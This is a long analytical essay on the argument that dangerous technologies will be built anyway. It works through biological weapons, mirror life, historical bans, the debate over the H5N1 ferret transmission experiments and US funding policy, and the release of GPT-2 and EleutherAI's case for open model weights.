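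The renunciation did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the treaty included no means of detecting violations. Once the defectors had revealed the programme, though, the American and British governments could demand that Moscow honour the treaty. They raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia was still refusing to open three military laboratories to outsiders.

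### Mirror life

A rival already had a programme in the case of biological weapons. Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, and many of the scientists best placed to try do not want them made.

Many of the molecules in living things, including DNA and the building blocks of proteins, could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria depend on molecules that fit together by shape, so they might fail to recognise or attack a mirror bacterium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by United Nations University, warns that mirror cells could spread through people and the environment while resisting natural barriers and predators. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research institute RAND, estimates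 that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned of the danger such cells would pose. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers in other countries then took up the subject. One of the 38, the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape "could be devastating for the entire world".

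The forecast could equally be used to argue for building mirror life. The UN board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make it was growing, and that falling costs could widen the range of people who might try. BBC Science Focus, which quotes this finding, reports that some experts worry about a terrorist, a rogue state or just a curious scientist. The argument for building is that if somebody is going to make a mirror bacterium anyway, careful scientists should make one first, so that others can test drugs and detectors on a real sample.

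The likeness premise is stronger here than in many other cases. Even if someone else might make the mirror version of a different species, it would share the property that makes mirror bacteria dangerous, so much of what scientists learned from one would apply to the other.

The case for independence is much weaker, because the first mirror cell would prove that mirror life is possible, and its makers would have solved the hardest problems for everyone who followed. They would also have a living sample that someone could steal and grow. If containment failed and a mirror bacterium established itself outdoors, it might be impossible to remove.

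Some of the work can be done more safely with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and whose risks the UN board considers low. Researchers can use them to study how the body responds and to develop tests. In February 2026, the World Health Organization encouraged research on useful mirror molecules but advised clear red lines around organisms that can copy themselves, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, which scientists devised without a mirror organism to work with.

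Experiments on molecules in a dish can't show how a whole cell would grow inside an animal or in soil, and a treatment that works on the parts might fail on the organism. But that is a weak reason to build a mirror bacterium now. If the capability is at least ten years away, defenders can do the harmless work first and reconsider if somebody else gets close, whereas a laboratory that has already made one can no longer choose to wait.

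Many scientists have separated the forecast that a technology will become possible from the recommendation to build it. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of those who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

Policy in late 2026 consists mostly of funding decisions and voluntary commitments. The United States will no longer give federal funding to mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on new American rules for dangerous biology. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and the right to new federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government also wants to control privately funded work, but needs Congress to pass a law. No country has banned mirror-life research by law, and scientists disagree about whether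 countries should.

UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for such work, according to the news site ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments.

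### How much people have given up

Biological weapons and mirror bacteria offer little to most people, so they are fairly easy to refuse. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to want but did not pursue. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates what people gave up by holding back.

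| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid |

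Geoengineering might cost only $1–10 billion a year, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most experiments, and governments then cite the lack of research as a reason not to proceed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how much a few scientists can influence the field. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on discussing geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

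Regulators had the same effect on nuclear power. American safety rules made plants about ten times more expensive to build, so companies built fewer and had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply. Ethics boards had a strong incentive to refuse challenge trials, because people blame a board that approves a trial in which someone dies but seldom blame one that delays a vaccine. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

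The dollar figures may exaggerate the temptation. A cooler planet is worth trillions of dollars to humanity, but nobody can charge everyone who benefits from it. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether particular actors could have captured closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

These cases also provide little evidence about whether restraint was wise. AI Impacts calls public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and by its own estimates at least 100,000 people died because challenge trials were not run. The cases are relevant to the arrival premise because they are evidence against the assumption that somebody will always build a technology if it is valuable enough.

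Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected a much longer list of candidate cases, and Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives examples from it. States have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological ("death dust") weapons. Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb that nobody built.

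The reasons varied. Some governments thought a project would cost too much or would not work, and bureaucratic fights ended other projects. Maas finds only a few cases in which people seem to have held back because of risks, treaty commitments or public pressure.

### When bans succeed

Sandberg compares bans that worked with bans that failed. He thinks bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved.

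The ban on blinding lasers is one of his more successful examples. The United Nations issued it in October 1995 as a protocol to an existing weapons treaty, and it came into force in July 1998. The Red Cross said that production and spread of the weapons had "appeared imminent", and called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. Most countries have supported the protocol. Armies have developed other lasers, meant to dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban.

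| Case | Hard to hide? | Little demand? | Single point of decision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | No | The ban has largely held |
| US biological weapons | Partly | No | Yes, the president | The programme ended |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | No | Not for enforcement | The programme grew in secret |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Within each country | Some countries stopped, others built |
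| Geoengineering | Yes, at full scale | Unclear | No | Few experiments, no deployment |
| Challenge trials | Yes | Unclear | No | Rare |
| Encryption in the 1990s | No | No | No | US export controls failed |

The three conditions fit most of these cases, though no case meets all of them. Demand seems to matter most. A blinding laser is small enough for an army to hide, and no single authority could enforce the protocol against such weapons, but few armies wanted to blind people. Soviet generals and scientists did want germ weapons, and nobody could inspect their laboratories.

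Geoengineering and challenge trials fit the condition about decisions less well. Many people had a say in both, which Sandberg associates with failure, yet restraint lasted for decades, probably because many of those people could say no. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, since each additional body that must approve a project makes it less likely to go ahead.

Mirror life currently meets Sandberg's conditions fairly well, except that no single authority is in charge. Few people have the necessary skills, and there is little demand for a living mirror cell. But the UN board expects the work to become cheaper and easier, which would make a ban harder to enforce.

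The American funding rule also has a discouraging precedent. In 1996 Congress stopped federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders carried on, some states paid for the research so that it would not move abroad, and the field is still active. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because patients and doctors badly wanted the treatments that embryo research might produce, and no similar group is asking for mirror bacteria.

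Sandberg concludes that none of the bans was fully effective, and he expects that somebody will sooner or later develop any deadly technology that needs little equipment. But he thinks bans affect researchers more than criminals, because most researchers work openly and depend on funding and reputation. That favours restricting a technology early, while only a few laboratories can build it.

Maas considers restraint harder for AI than in many past cases. People have more often given up technologies that had long, uncertain development paths and no profitable uses along the way, or that the public disliked. AI has fewer of these features. AI Impacts adds that a restriction as effective as the one on nuclear power might not be enough for AI, because a single powerful system could pose a global risk.

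### What the historical record leaves out

The history of technology mainly records what people built. Nuclear weapons have museums and a vast literature, while a weapon that a committee rejected may leave little or no record. Maas argues that this leads people to underestimate how often restraint happens. People also explain restraint away by assuming that a government that dropped a project must have known it would fail. If Truman had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1950, before its weapons were ready, historians might now describe biological weapons as a technology that never worked.

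Some technologies are weak examples of restraint because hardly anyone wanted them. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the bans held simply because demand was low. A 1977 treaty prohibits the hostile use of weather modification, but American attempts at it in Vietnam had been limited and unreliable, and useful weather weapons still do not exist. The arrival premise is false in these cases, but we can learn little from them about a technology that companies and armies are eager to have.

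Some technologies on these lists have only been delayed. Maas includes the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device invented in 1733, about five thousand years after people began to weave, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. Geoengineering could still go ahead within a few decades. Such cases are compatible with the technological completion conjecture, but a delay of several decades is enough to defeat the argument from inevitability.

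Secrecy also makes it harder to know which bans have worked. Before 1989, a list of countries that had given up biological weapons might well have included the Soviet Union, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention and denied having any, although the Sverdlovsk outbreak had raised suspicions. Lists of successful bans are therefore least reliable for technologies that a government can develop in ordinary-looking laboratories.

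## Experiments that made bird flu spread between mammals

More than a decade before the warning about mirror bacteria, virologists faced a similar choice over bird flu, and two teams went ahead.

H5N1 is a bird flu that kills poultry in large numbers and sometimes infects people who handle sick birds. By 2011, about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. The virus did not spread easily from one person to another, and some experts believed it never would. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, each led a team that tried to find out in the laboratory whether it could.

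### The ferret experiments

Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. They used ferrets because flu spreads between ferrets much as it does between people. Fouchier's team altered an H5N1 virus, and Kawaoka's made a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus. When each team tested its new virus, infected ferrets passed it to healthy ones without touching them.

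News of the results leaked in late 2011, before either team had published. CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*, a 2014 news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how the US government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed both papers and, in December 2011, recommended removing key details for fear that publishing them could lead to the release of a dangerous virus. The teams supplied more information and clarified their manuscripts, and in March 2012 the board agreed to full publication, though it was divided over Fouchier's paper. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June. Other laboratories later did similar experiments with other bird flu viruses.

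### Why make such a virus on purpose?

Fouchier and Kawaoka defended their work by arguing that a version of H5N1 that spread between people might emerge naturally, since the virus was circulating in birds and constantly mutating. If virologists made something like it first, they argued, scientists would learn which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses, and governments could choose and stockpile vaccines before a pandemic began.

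Kawaoka claimed that the experiments were also useful to governments deciding whether to replace expiring stockpiles of H5N1 vaccine. Before the experiments, some experts had argued that the stockpiles were unnecessary because H5N1 would never cause a pandemic. Kawaoka said the ferret results had shown that the virus had pandemic potential and that the stockpiles should continue.

If that is right, the experiments supplied some evidence for the premise they relied on, that such a virus would emerge anyway, by weakening the case that H5N1 could not adapt to mammals. But they could not show how likely a natural version was or how soon it would come. Spread between ferrets also did not prove that the virus would spread between people.

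The best-known critics were two epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Alison Galvani of Yale. They doubted that governments had needed the warning. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, a reply to Fouchier and Kawaoka, they pointed out that the United States had stockpiled tens of millions of doses of H5N1 vaccine despite the sceptics. In June 2014, Kawaoka's group reported making a virus resembling the 1918 pandemic strain, and Kawaoka said the result strongly supported stockpiling antiviral drugs. Lipsitch and Galvani made the same complaint here, answering that stockpiling the drugs had already been sensible, so the experiment could not be credited for it.

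### Would the wild virus resemble the laboratory's?

A month earlier, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had set out their main objections in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. One was to the premise that a virus made in the laboratory will resemble the one that emerges naturally. An experiment tries only a few of the genetic routes through which a bird virus could start spreading between people, and nobody can know whether evolution will take one of them. A vaccine that matches the laboratory virus might therefore not match the virus that starts a pandemic.

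The same mutation often has different effects in different viruses, because its effect can depend on the rest of the virus's genes. Geneticists call this epistasis. It weakens the case that a list of warning signs is more useful than a single matching virus. In 2013, researchers at MIT took mutations that had helped an engineered virus attach to human cells and put them into a more recent H5N1 virus from birds. The recent virus did not gain the same ability.

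A mutation that appeared during the 2009 flu pandemic caused alarm because several studies had linked it to more severe and more transmissible flu. Two further studies, one of them from Fouchier's own laboratory, found that it had no such effect in the pandemic strain.

Kawaoka replied that gain-of-function experiments with H5N1 had identified some mutations that are well-established signs of adaptation to mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani found this ironic, because one of his two examples was the mutation that had caused the false alarm in 2009. They added that researchers had both claimed and disproved its universal importance before the ferret experiments.

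It is harder to dismiss Kawaoka's more modest claim that the ferret results might help officials decide which H5N1 viruses deserve attention first. Many of these viruses circulate at once, and nobody can afford to make a vaccine against each. Lipsitch and Galvani thought the results would help with this only if a wild virus happened to match the laboratory's exactly. That seems too strict, since a clue that is sometimes wrong can still improve the ranking. But the less reliable the results are as a guide, the less risk they can justify.

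The ferret tests also had a statistical weakness, since many published experiments used only two to four pairs of animals. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that finding out when ferrets reliably predict what happens in people would take an impractically large number of experiments, with many more pairs in each.

### Safer ways to get the same protection

Lipsitch and Galvani proposed two kinds of alternative. The first kind would study the same biology with less danger. Researchers can test single flu proteins in the laboratory, use computers to model how the proteins behave, or compare the genes of bird viruses with those of viruses taken from infected people. They can also trace how today's seasonal flu viruses evolved from bird viruses, which is safer because people already have some immunity to seasonal flu. These methods are usually cheaper, so researchers can examine many more variants.

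Other alternatives would protect people without anyone needing to understand how bird flu adapts. They include "universal" vaccines that would work against many strains, new antiviral drugs and faster vaccine manufacturing. They would all help against a pandemic strain that no laboratory had anticipated, so they depend much less on how closely laboratory strains resemble the one that emerges.

Fouchier agreed that the research on the first list was important and said it was already underway. But he insisted that it could never show conclusively how flu adapts to mammals, because proof required experiments with infectious viruses. Kawaoka warned that H5N1 grows much faster than seasonal flu and infects different cells and organs, so results from seasonal viruses or isolated proteins could be "highly misleading".

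Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of transmission between people would ultimately require work with whole viruses. They disagreed with Fouchier and Kawaoka mostly about what an alternative had to achieve. The US Department of Health and Human Services, the main funder of these experiments, would pay for them only if no safer method could answer the same scientific question. A scientist who asks exactly what makes H5N1 spread between ferrets can nearly always meet that test, because no other experiment answers that question. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted a test based on public health benefit, which the experiment would fail if a universal vaccine would save as many lives, even though the scientific question remained open.

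The argument from inevitability assumes that there is no safer way to get the same protection. Fouchier and Kawaoka made a good case that their experiments gave unique knowledge, but a much weaker case that they gave unique protection.

### How likely is an accident?

The two sides disagreed most about containment. Lipsitch and Galvani started from an estimate that American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, have two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They considered a hypothetical programme of ten laboratories running for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

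They also cited models in which a single accidental flu infection has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying the two chances gives the whole programme about a 1% to 11% chance of starting one.

Fouchier objected to both inputs. The American data covered eleven infections in seven years, none of which was viral, fatal or passed on to anyone else. He acknowledged that a few laboratory workers elsewhere had caught SARS, but said that their laboratories fell below international standards and that no widespread outbreak had followed. He concluded that the risk to the public was negligible. In their June 2014 reply, Lipsitch and Galvani complained that supporters of the experiments had called them "safe" but that none had offered an alternative numerical estimate of the risk.

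A defender could reach a far lower estimate, as these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a laboratory with extra precautions has a tenth of the usual infection rate, and that vaccinating staff, giving them antiviral drugs and quarantining anyone exposed each cut the chance of an outbreak by a factor of ten.

| Step | Lipsitch and Galvani's inputs | With four tenfold reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
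| Laboratory-years | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one infection | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that an infection starts an outbreak | 5–60% | 0.005–0.06% |
| Chance that the programme starts an outbreak | 0.9–11% | 0.0001–0.0012% |

Four assumptions that each sound reasonable have made the answer about ten thousand times smaller. A few more like them would make it millions of times smaller. If an outbreak killed a million people, the expected toll would be 9,000 to 110,000 deaths with the first set of inputs and 1 to 12 with the second. In each case, the research would need to save at least that many lives to be worthwhile.

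The accident record is too small to support a figure as low as the second. Eleven infections at a rate of two per 1,000 laboratory-years imply a record of about 5,500 laboratory-years. Even if all those laboratories had worked only with viruses and had no viral infections, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.5 per 1,000, a quarter of the rate Lipsitch and Galvani used. Most of the reduction therefore has to come from confidence in the safeguards, which tend to fail together. For example, a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither quarantine nor take antiviral drugs.

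Eleven cases without onward spread are also weak evidence about flu, which usually spreads more easily than the bacteria in that record. Lipsitch and Galvani added that in other countries, including China, some infections acquired in laboratories certified at level 3 or 4 had spread to other people.

They and Fouchier were partly estimating different risks. He was defending well-run laboratories such as his own, and they agreed that the world's leading virology laboratories probably had a very low chance of an accident. They were more worried about the whole field. Published results make it easier for less careful laboratories to repeat and extend the work, and each new laboratory adds to the total risk. Publication is also a problem for the independence premise, which holds for viruses in wild birds but not for other virologists, because they read the papers.

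The worst precedent is an H1N1 flu virus that reappeared in 1977 after about two decades' absence and circulated until 2009. Its origin is disputed. A 1992 article co-written by Kawaoka reported that the virus was genetically identical to a strain from 1950 and had most likely spent the years between in a freezer. Lipsitch and Galvani thought a laboratory accident was the most likely explanation. Fouchier called that far-fetched and suggested other possibilities, including a vaccine trial that went wrong, but agreed that the virus had returned through some kind of mistake. Such a trial would be poor evidence about modern laboratories, but it would still mean that people studying or fighting flu had started a worldwide epidemic. That is hard to reconcile with Fouchier's statement that "scientific research has never triggered a virus pandemic".

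### Did the findings improve surveillance or vaccines?

A mutation can serve as a warning only if someone samples the right bird, sequences the virus, publishes the result quickly, recognises the danger and acts. The ferret experiments could help only with recognising the danger.

Between 2008 and 2013, governments reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, involving over five million birds. Over the same period, scientists submitted about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds to the main American database, and most were more than eight months old by the time anyone else could see them. The delay was much the same more than a decade later, and a dangerous strain could spread widely in that time. Avian Flu Diary's *IJID Review Article* (2026) cites an average of seven months to submit an H5N1 sequence to GISAID, the other main flu database, with some taking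 one to two years.

Even a clear warning may not lead to action. By 2014, scientists knew that another bird flu virus, H7N9, attached well to human cells, spread through the air between ferrets and had probably passed between people several times. Yet most live bird markets in China stayed open. Lipsitch and Galvani doubted that a suspicious sequence in a database would prompt a faster response.

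Monitoring wild birds may also give no warning of mutations that adapt the virus to mammals. The Cattle Site's *Bird flu surges in US poultry as wild migration spreads virus* describes a 2026 study of D1.1, an H5N1 variant that spread across North America from late 2024. Researchers compared viruses from infected people with viruses from wild birds. They found none of the human viruses' mammal-adapted mutations in the birds, and concluded that these mutations had probably arisen during the human infections.

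Knowing the mutations is more useful once a person is ill. Health agencies sequence viruses from patients and check them for known signs of adaptation, as they did with two cases in Oregon in late 2026. Gain-of-function experiments have contributed to the lists of mutations they check for, though how much is disputed. Checking for them helps officials assess an infection only after someone has caught it, so the benefit is smaller than the one promised.

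The promised help with vaccines is also doubtful. Vaccine developers said they did not need to know in molecular detail how a virus spreads, and had made many vaccines without this knowledge. The ferret results may have strengthened the case for keeping the H5N1 stockpile, but American officials had built it before those results appeared.

The weakest parts of the case for building the viruses were therefore the claims that they would resemble viruses that emerged naturally, that building them would help protect people, and that there was no safer route. People have had at least fourteen years to act on any warning the experiments gave. They could have used that time to speed up the reporting of sequences, but the seven-month delay suggests that they largely did not.

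### What H5N1 did in nature

H5N1 has spread widely since 2012. The D1.1 genotype first turned up in a wild duck in Alaska in October 2024, then spread among ducks and geese along all the North American migration routes. By August 2026 H5N1 had reached birds in Australia and New Zealand, according to WHO's *Asia-Pacific regional influenza network sharpens focus on avian influenza preparedness* (2026).

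H5N1 also began to spread among American dairy cattle. Vet Candy's *H5N1 Avian Influenza Detected in Texas Dairy Herd*, a report from September 2025, counted 1,079 infected herds in 17 states since early 2024. So an H5N1 virus that could spread between mammals did emerge naturally, but in a different animal from the one in the experiments, and it probably spreads more through milking than through the air.

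The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) recorded 1,002 human infections in 25 countries between January 2003 and 7 August 2026, of which 479 were fatal. The American cases have been much milder. The Center for Health Security (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, listed 71 infections and two deaths by late May 2026. Of the 71, 41 people had been exposed to dairy herds, 24 to poultry farms or culling and three to other animals, while the source of the other three infections is unknown. The difference in death rates probably has several causes. The strains differ, and American officials test farm workers with mild symptoms such as sore eyes, whereas doctors in many earlier outbreaks mostly found people ill enough to go to hospital.

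Five more Americans caught the virus in October and November 2026, three in Washington State and two in Oregon. At least four worked on dairy farms with infected cattle. One, who had other health problems, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. It also reports no evidence that the virus passed between people in the Washington cases. A European assessment reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that nobody had found new infections among close contacts of any of the five.

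A case in Asia the same month was harder to explain. On 2 November, screening at the Chinese border detected H5N1 in a trader from Vietnam who knew of no contact with poultry or other infected animals. Avian Flu Diary reports that the man later tested negative, as did two members of his household.

Bird flu had shown no sustained transmission between people by early December 2026. In May, three international agencies had judged its effect on global public health to be minor so far, but warned that this assessment could change rapidly (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026).

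### Why the absence of a pandemic does not settle the question

A rare event can be a serious threat and still not happen for a long time. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that H5N1 will start to spread steadily between people. If that chance is 20%, the probability of fourteen years without a pandemic is only 4%. If it is 5%, the probability is 49%, and if it is 1%, the probability is 87%.

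The years since 2012 are therefore good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but they do little to distinguish a 1% annual chance from a 5% one. Somebody who thought those two figures equally likely in 2012 should now favour the lower one by less than two to one. The difference is large for planning, because a 5% annual chance means a 40% chance within ten years, compared with about 10% for a 1% annual chance.

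The chance may also have changed. H5N1 now infects cattle across much of the United States, exposing farm workers who had little contact with it in 2012. If adaptive mutations tend to arise during human infections, as the D1.1 study suggests, each infected worker is another opportunity for such mutations. On the other hand, more than a thousand known human infections since 2003, and probably many undetected ones, have not led to a pandemic, which may mean that the remaining barrier is high.

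So far the arrival premise has been wrong about timing. If virologists had waited in 2011, they would have had at least fifteen years to try the safer methods first. They could not have known this at the time, and a natural pandemic in 2013 would have made waiting look foolish. The delay can also make an engineered virus less similar to the wild ones, because wild H5N1 keeps evolving. By 2013, the MIT experiment had shown that mutations from an engineered virus did not work the same way in a more recent wild strain, so an experiment done too early may teach people about a virus that no longer circulates.

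### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

Flu researchers made the first attempt at restraint themselves. In January 2012, during the argument over publication, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. It lasted until January 2013, when they resumed, and the US health department introduced its rule that it would fund such work only if no safer method could answer the same question. The benefits also had to justify the risks, but Lipsitch and Galvani noted in 2014 that nobody had made public an analysis weighing the two.

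In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and instead required a panel to review such projects before the health department funded them. A 2024 policy covered more pathogens and more kinds of experiment.

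The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

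Meanwhile 40 research projects were on hold. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat, as Huxiu reports.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

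- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ferret experiments aimed at the fourth outcome, and probably the fifth. Researchers may still receive funding for work that might lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent body reviews it to make sure it will not cross the line.

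The policy seems to reject outright the argument that dangerous research is justified because nature will probably produce the same thing anyway. It describes some research as too dangerous to do "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition says reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. This brings back the comparison of risks and benefits that the ban was meant to end, and makes it hard for researchers to tell in advance what the government will fund.

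Scientists on both sides have complained about the policy. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down some of this work would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

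The policy also has gaps. It does not stop privately funded experiments, although institutions that receive federal life-science money must report any that fall under its definitions. It generally allows researchers to design dangerous organisms on a computer, as long as they don't make them. It can influence foreign laboratories only if they seek US funding. In 2014 this funding gave the US government considerable influence, because its health department was the main sponsor of these experiments and had approved Fouchier's work in the Netherlands.

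Agencies still had to turn the policy into detailed rules. One passage gave them 120 days to issue guidance and another gave them 180, so the guidance was due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Meanwhile, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that projects NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready.

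## The release of language model weights

The virologists disagreed about publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus, whereas AI developers have to decide whether to publish the model itself. A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a developer lets anyone download them, the model has open weights. People can then modify the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and customers use it through a service that the developer can monitor and switch off.

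Developers who publish weights often say that other people will soon have the same capability anyway.

### GPT-2 and its imitators

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam in bulk. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's hope that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give AI researchers "more time to have a discussion".

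According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), most academics in the field thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, but predicted that somebody would put an equivalent online "within a few months". He thought a delay would still give lawmakers a chance to respond, and that researchers should practise restraint on a fairly harmless model before they had a dangerous one. He also conceded that the companies and governments with most to gain from misusing such a model could afford to build their own.

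Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to copy the full model that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the work had taken about 200 hours and cost €600–800, on top of a great deal of computing power that Google lent him free. He announced that he would publish the copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He still planned to publish after an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff, but a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, changed his mind by arguing that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published, so withholding it mattered only for setting a norm.

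OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. Some had copied OpenAI's policy of releasing small versions first. Soon afterwards two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained a full-sized copy and put it online. Google donated the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that a huge number of people could train such a copy, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing theirs was a reasonable step towards defence.

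The release of GPT-2's weights is nearly a standard example of the unilateralist's curse. Several groups held back for months, but a release by just one was enough to end the restraint. OpenAI itself published the full model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it.

The forecast that GPT-2 would arrive anyway was correct, and the model soon became far easier to build. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) puts the cost of training an equivalent at around $20. The forecast of harm was less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. During the nine-month delay, OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. The delay did little harm or good. If GPT-2 had been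 as dangerous as OpenAI feared, nine months would not have been enough to produce a working defence.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing a larger model

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and the company kept its weights private. In 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build a public equivalent. In 2021 EleutherAI explained why it thought this would do more good than harm.

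EleutherAI's main claim was that more than 99% of the damage had occurred when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that a developer could get such a model by enlarging a known design, so anyone with enough money could follow. OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best, and EleutherAI listed six large models that other organisations had built. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

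The six months referred to how soon a well-funded organisation could build such a model, not how soon the public could download one. Openly published models comparable to GPT-3 took about two years to appear. In the meantime, a person who could not afford to train a model could get one only if somebody gave it away. EleutherAI's argument therefore works if the most dangerous people can afford to train their own, which a hostile government can but a fraudster or a lone extremist usually can't.

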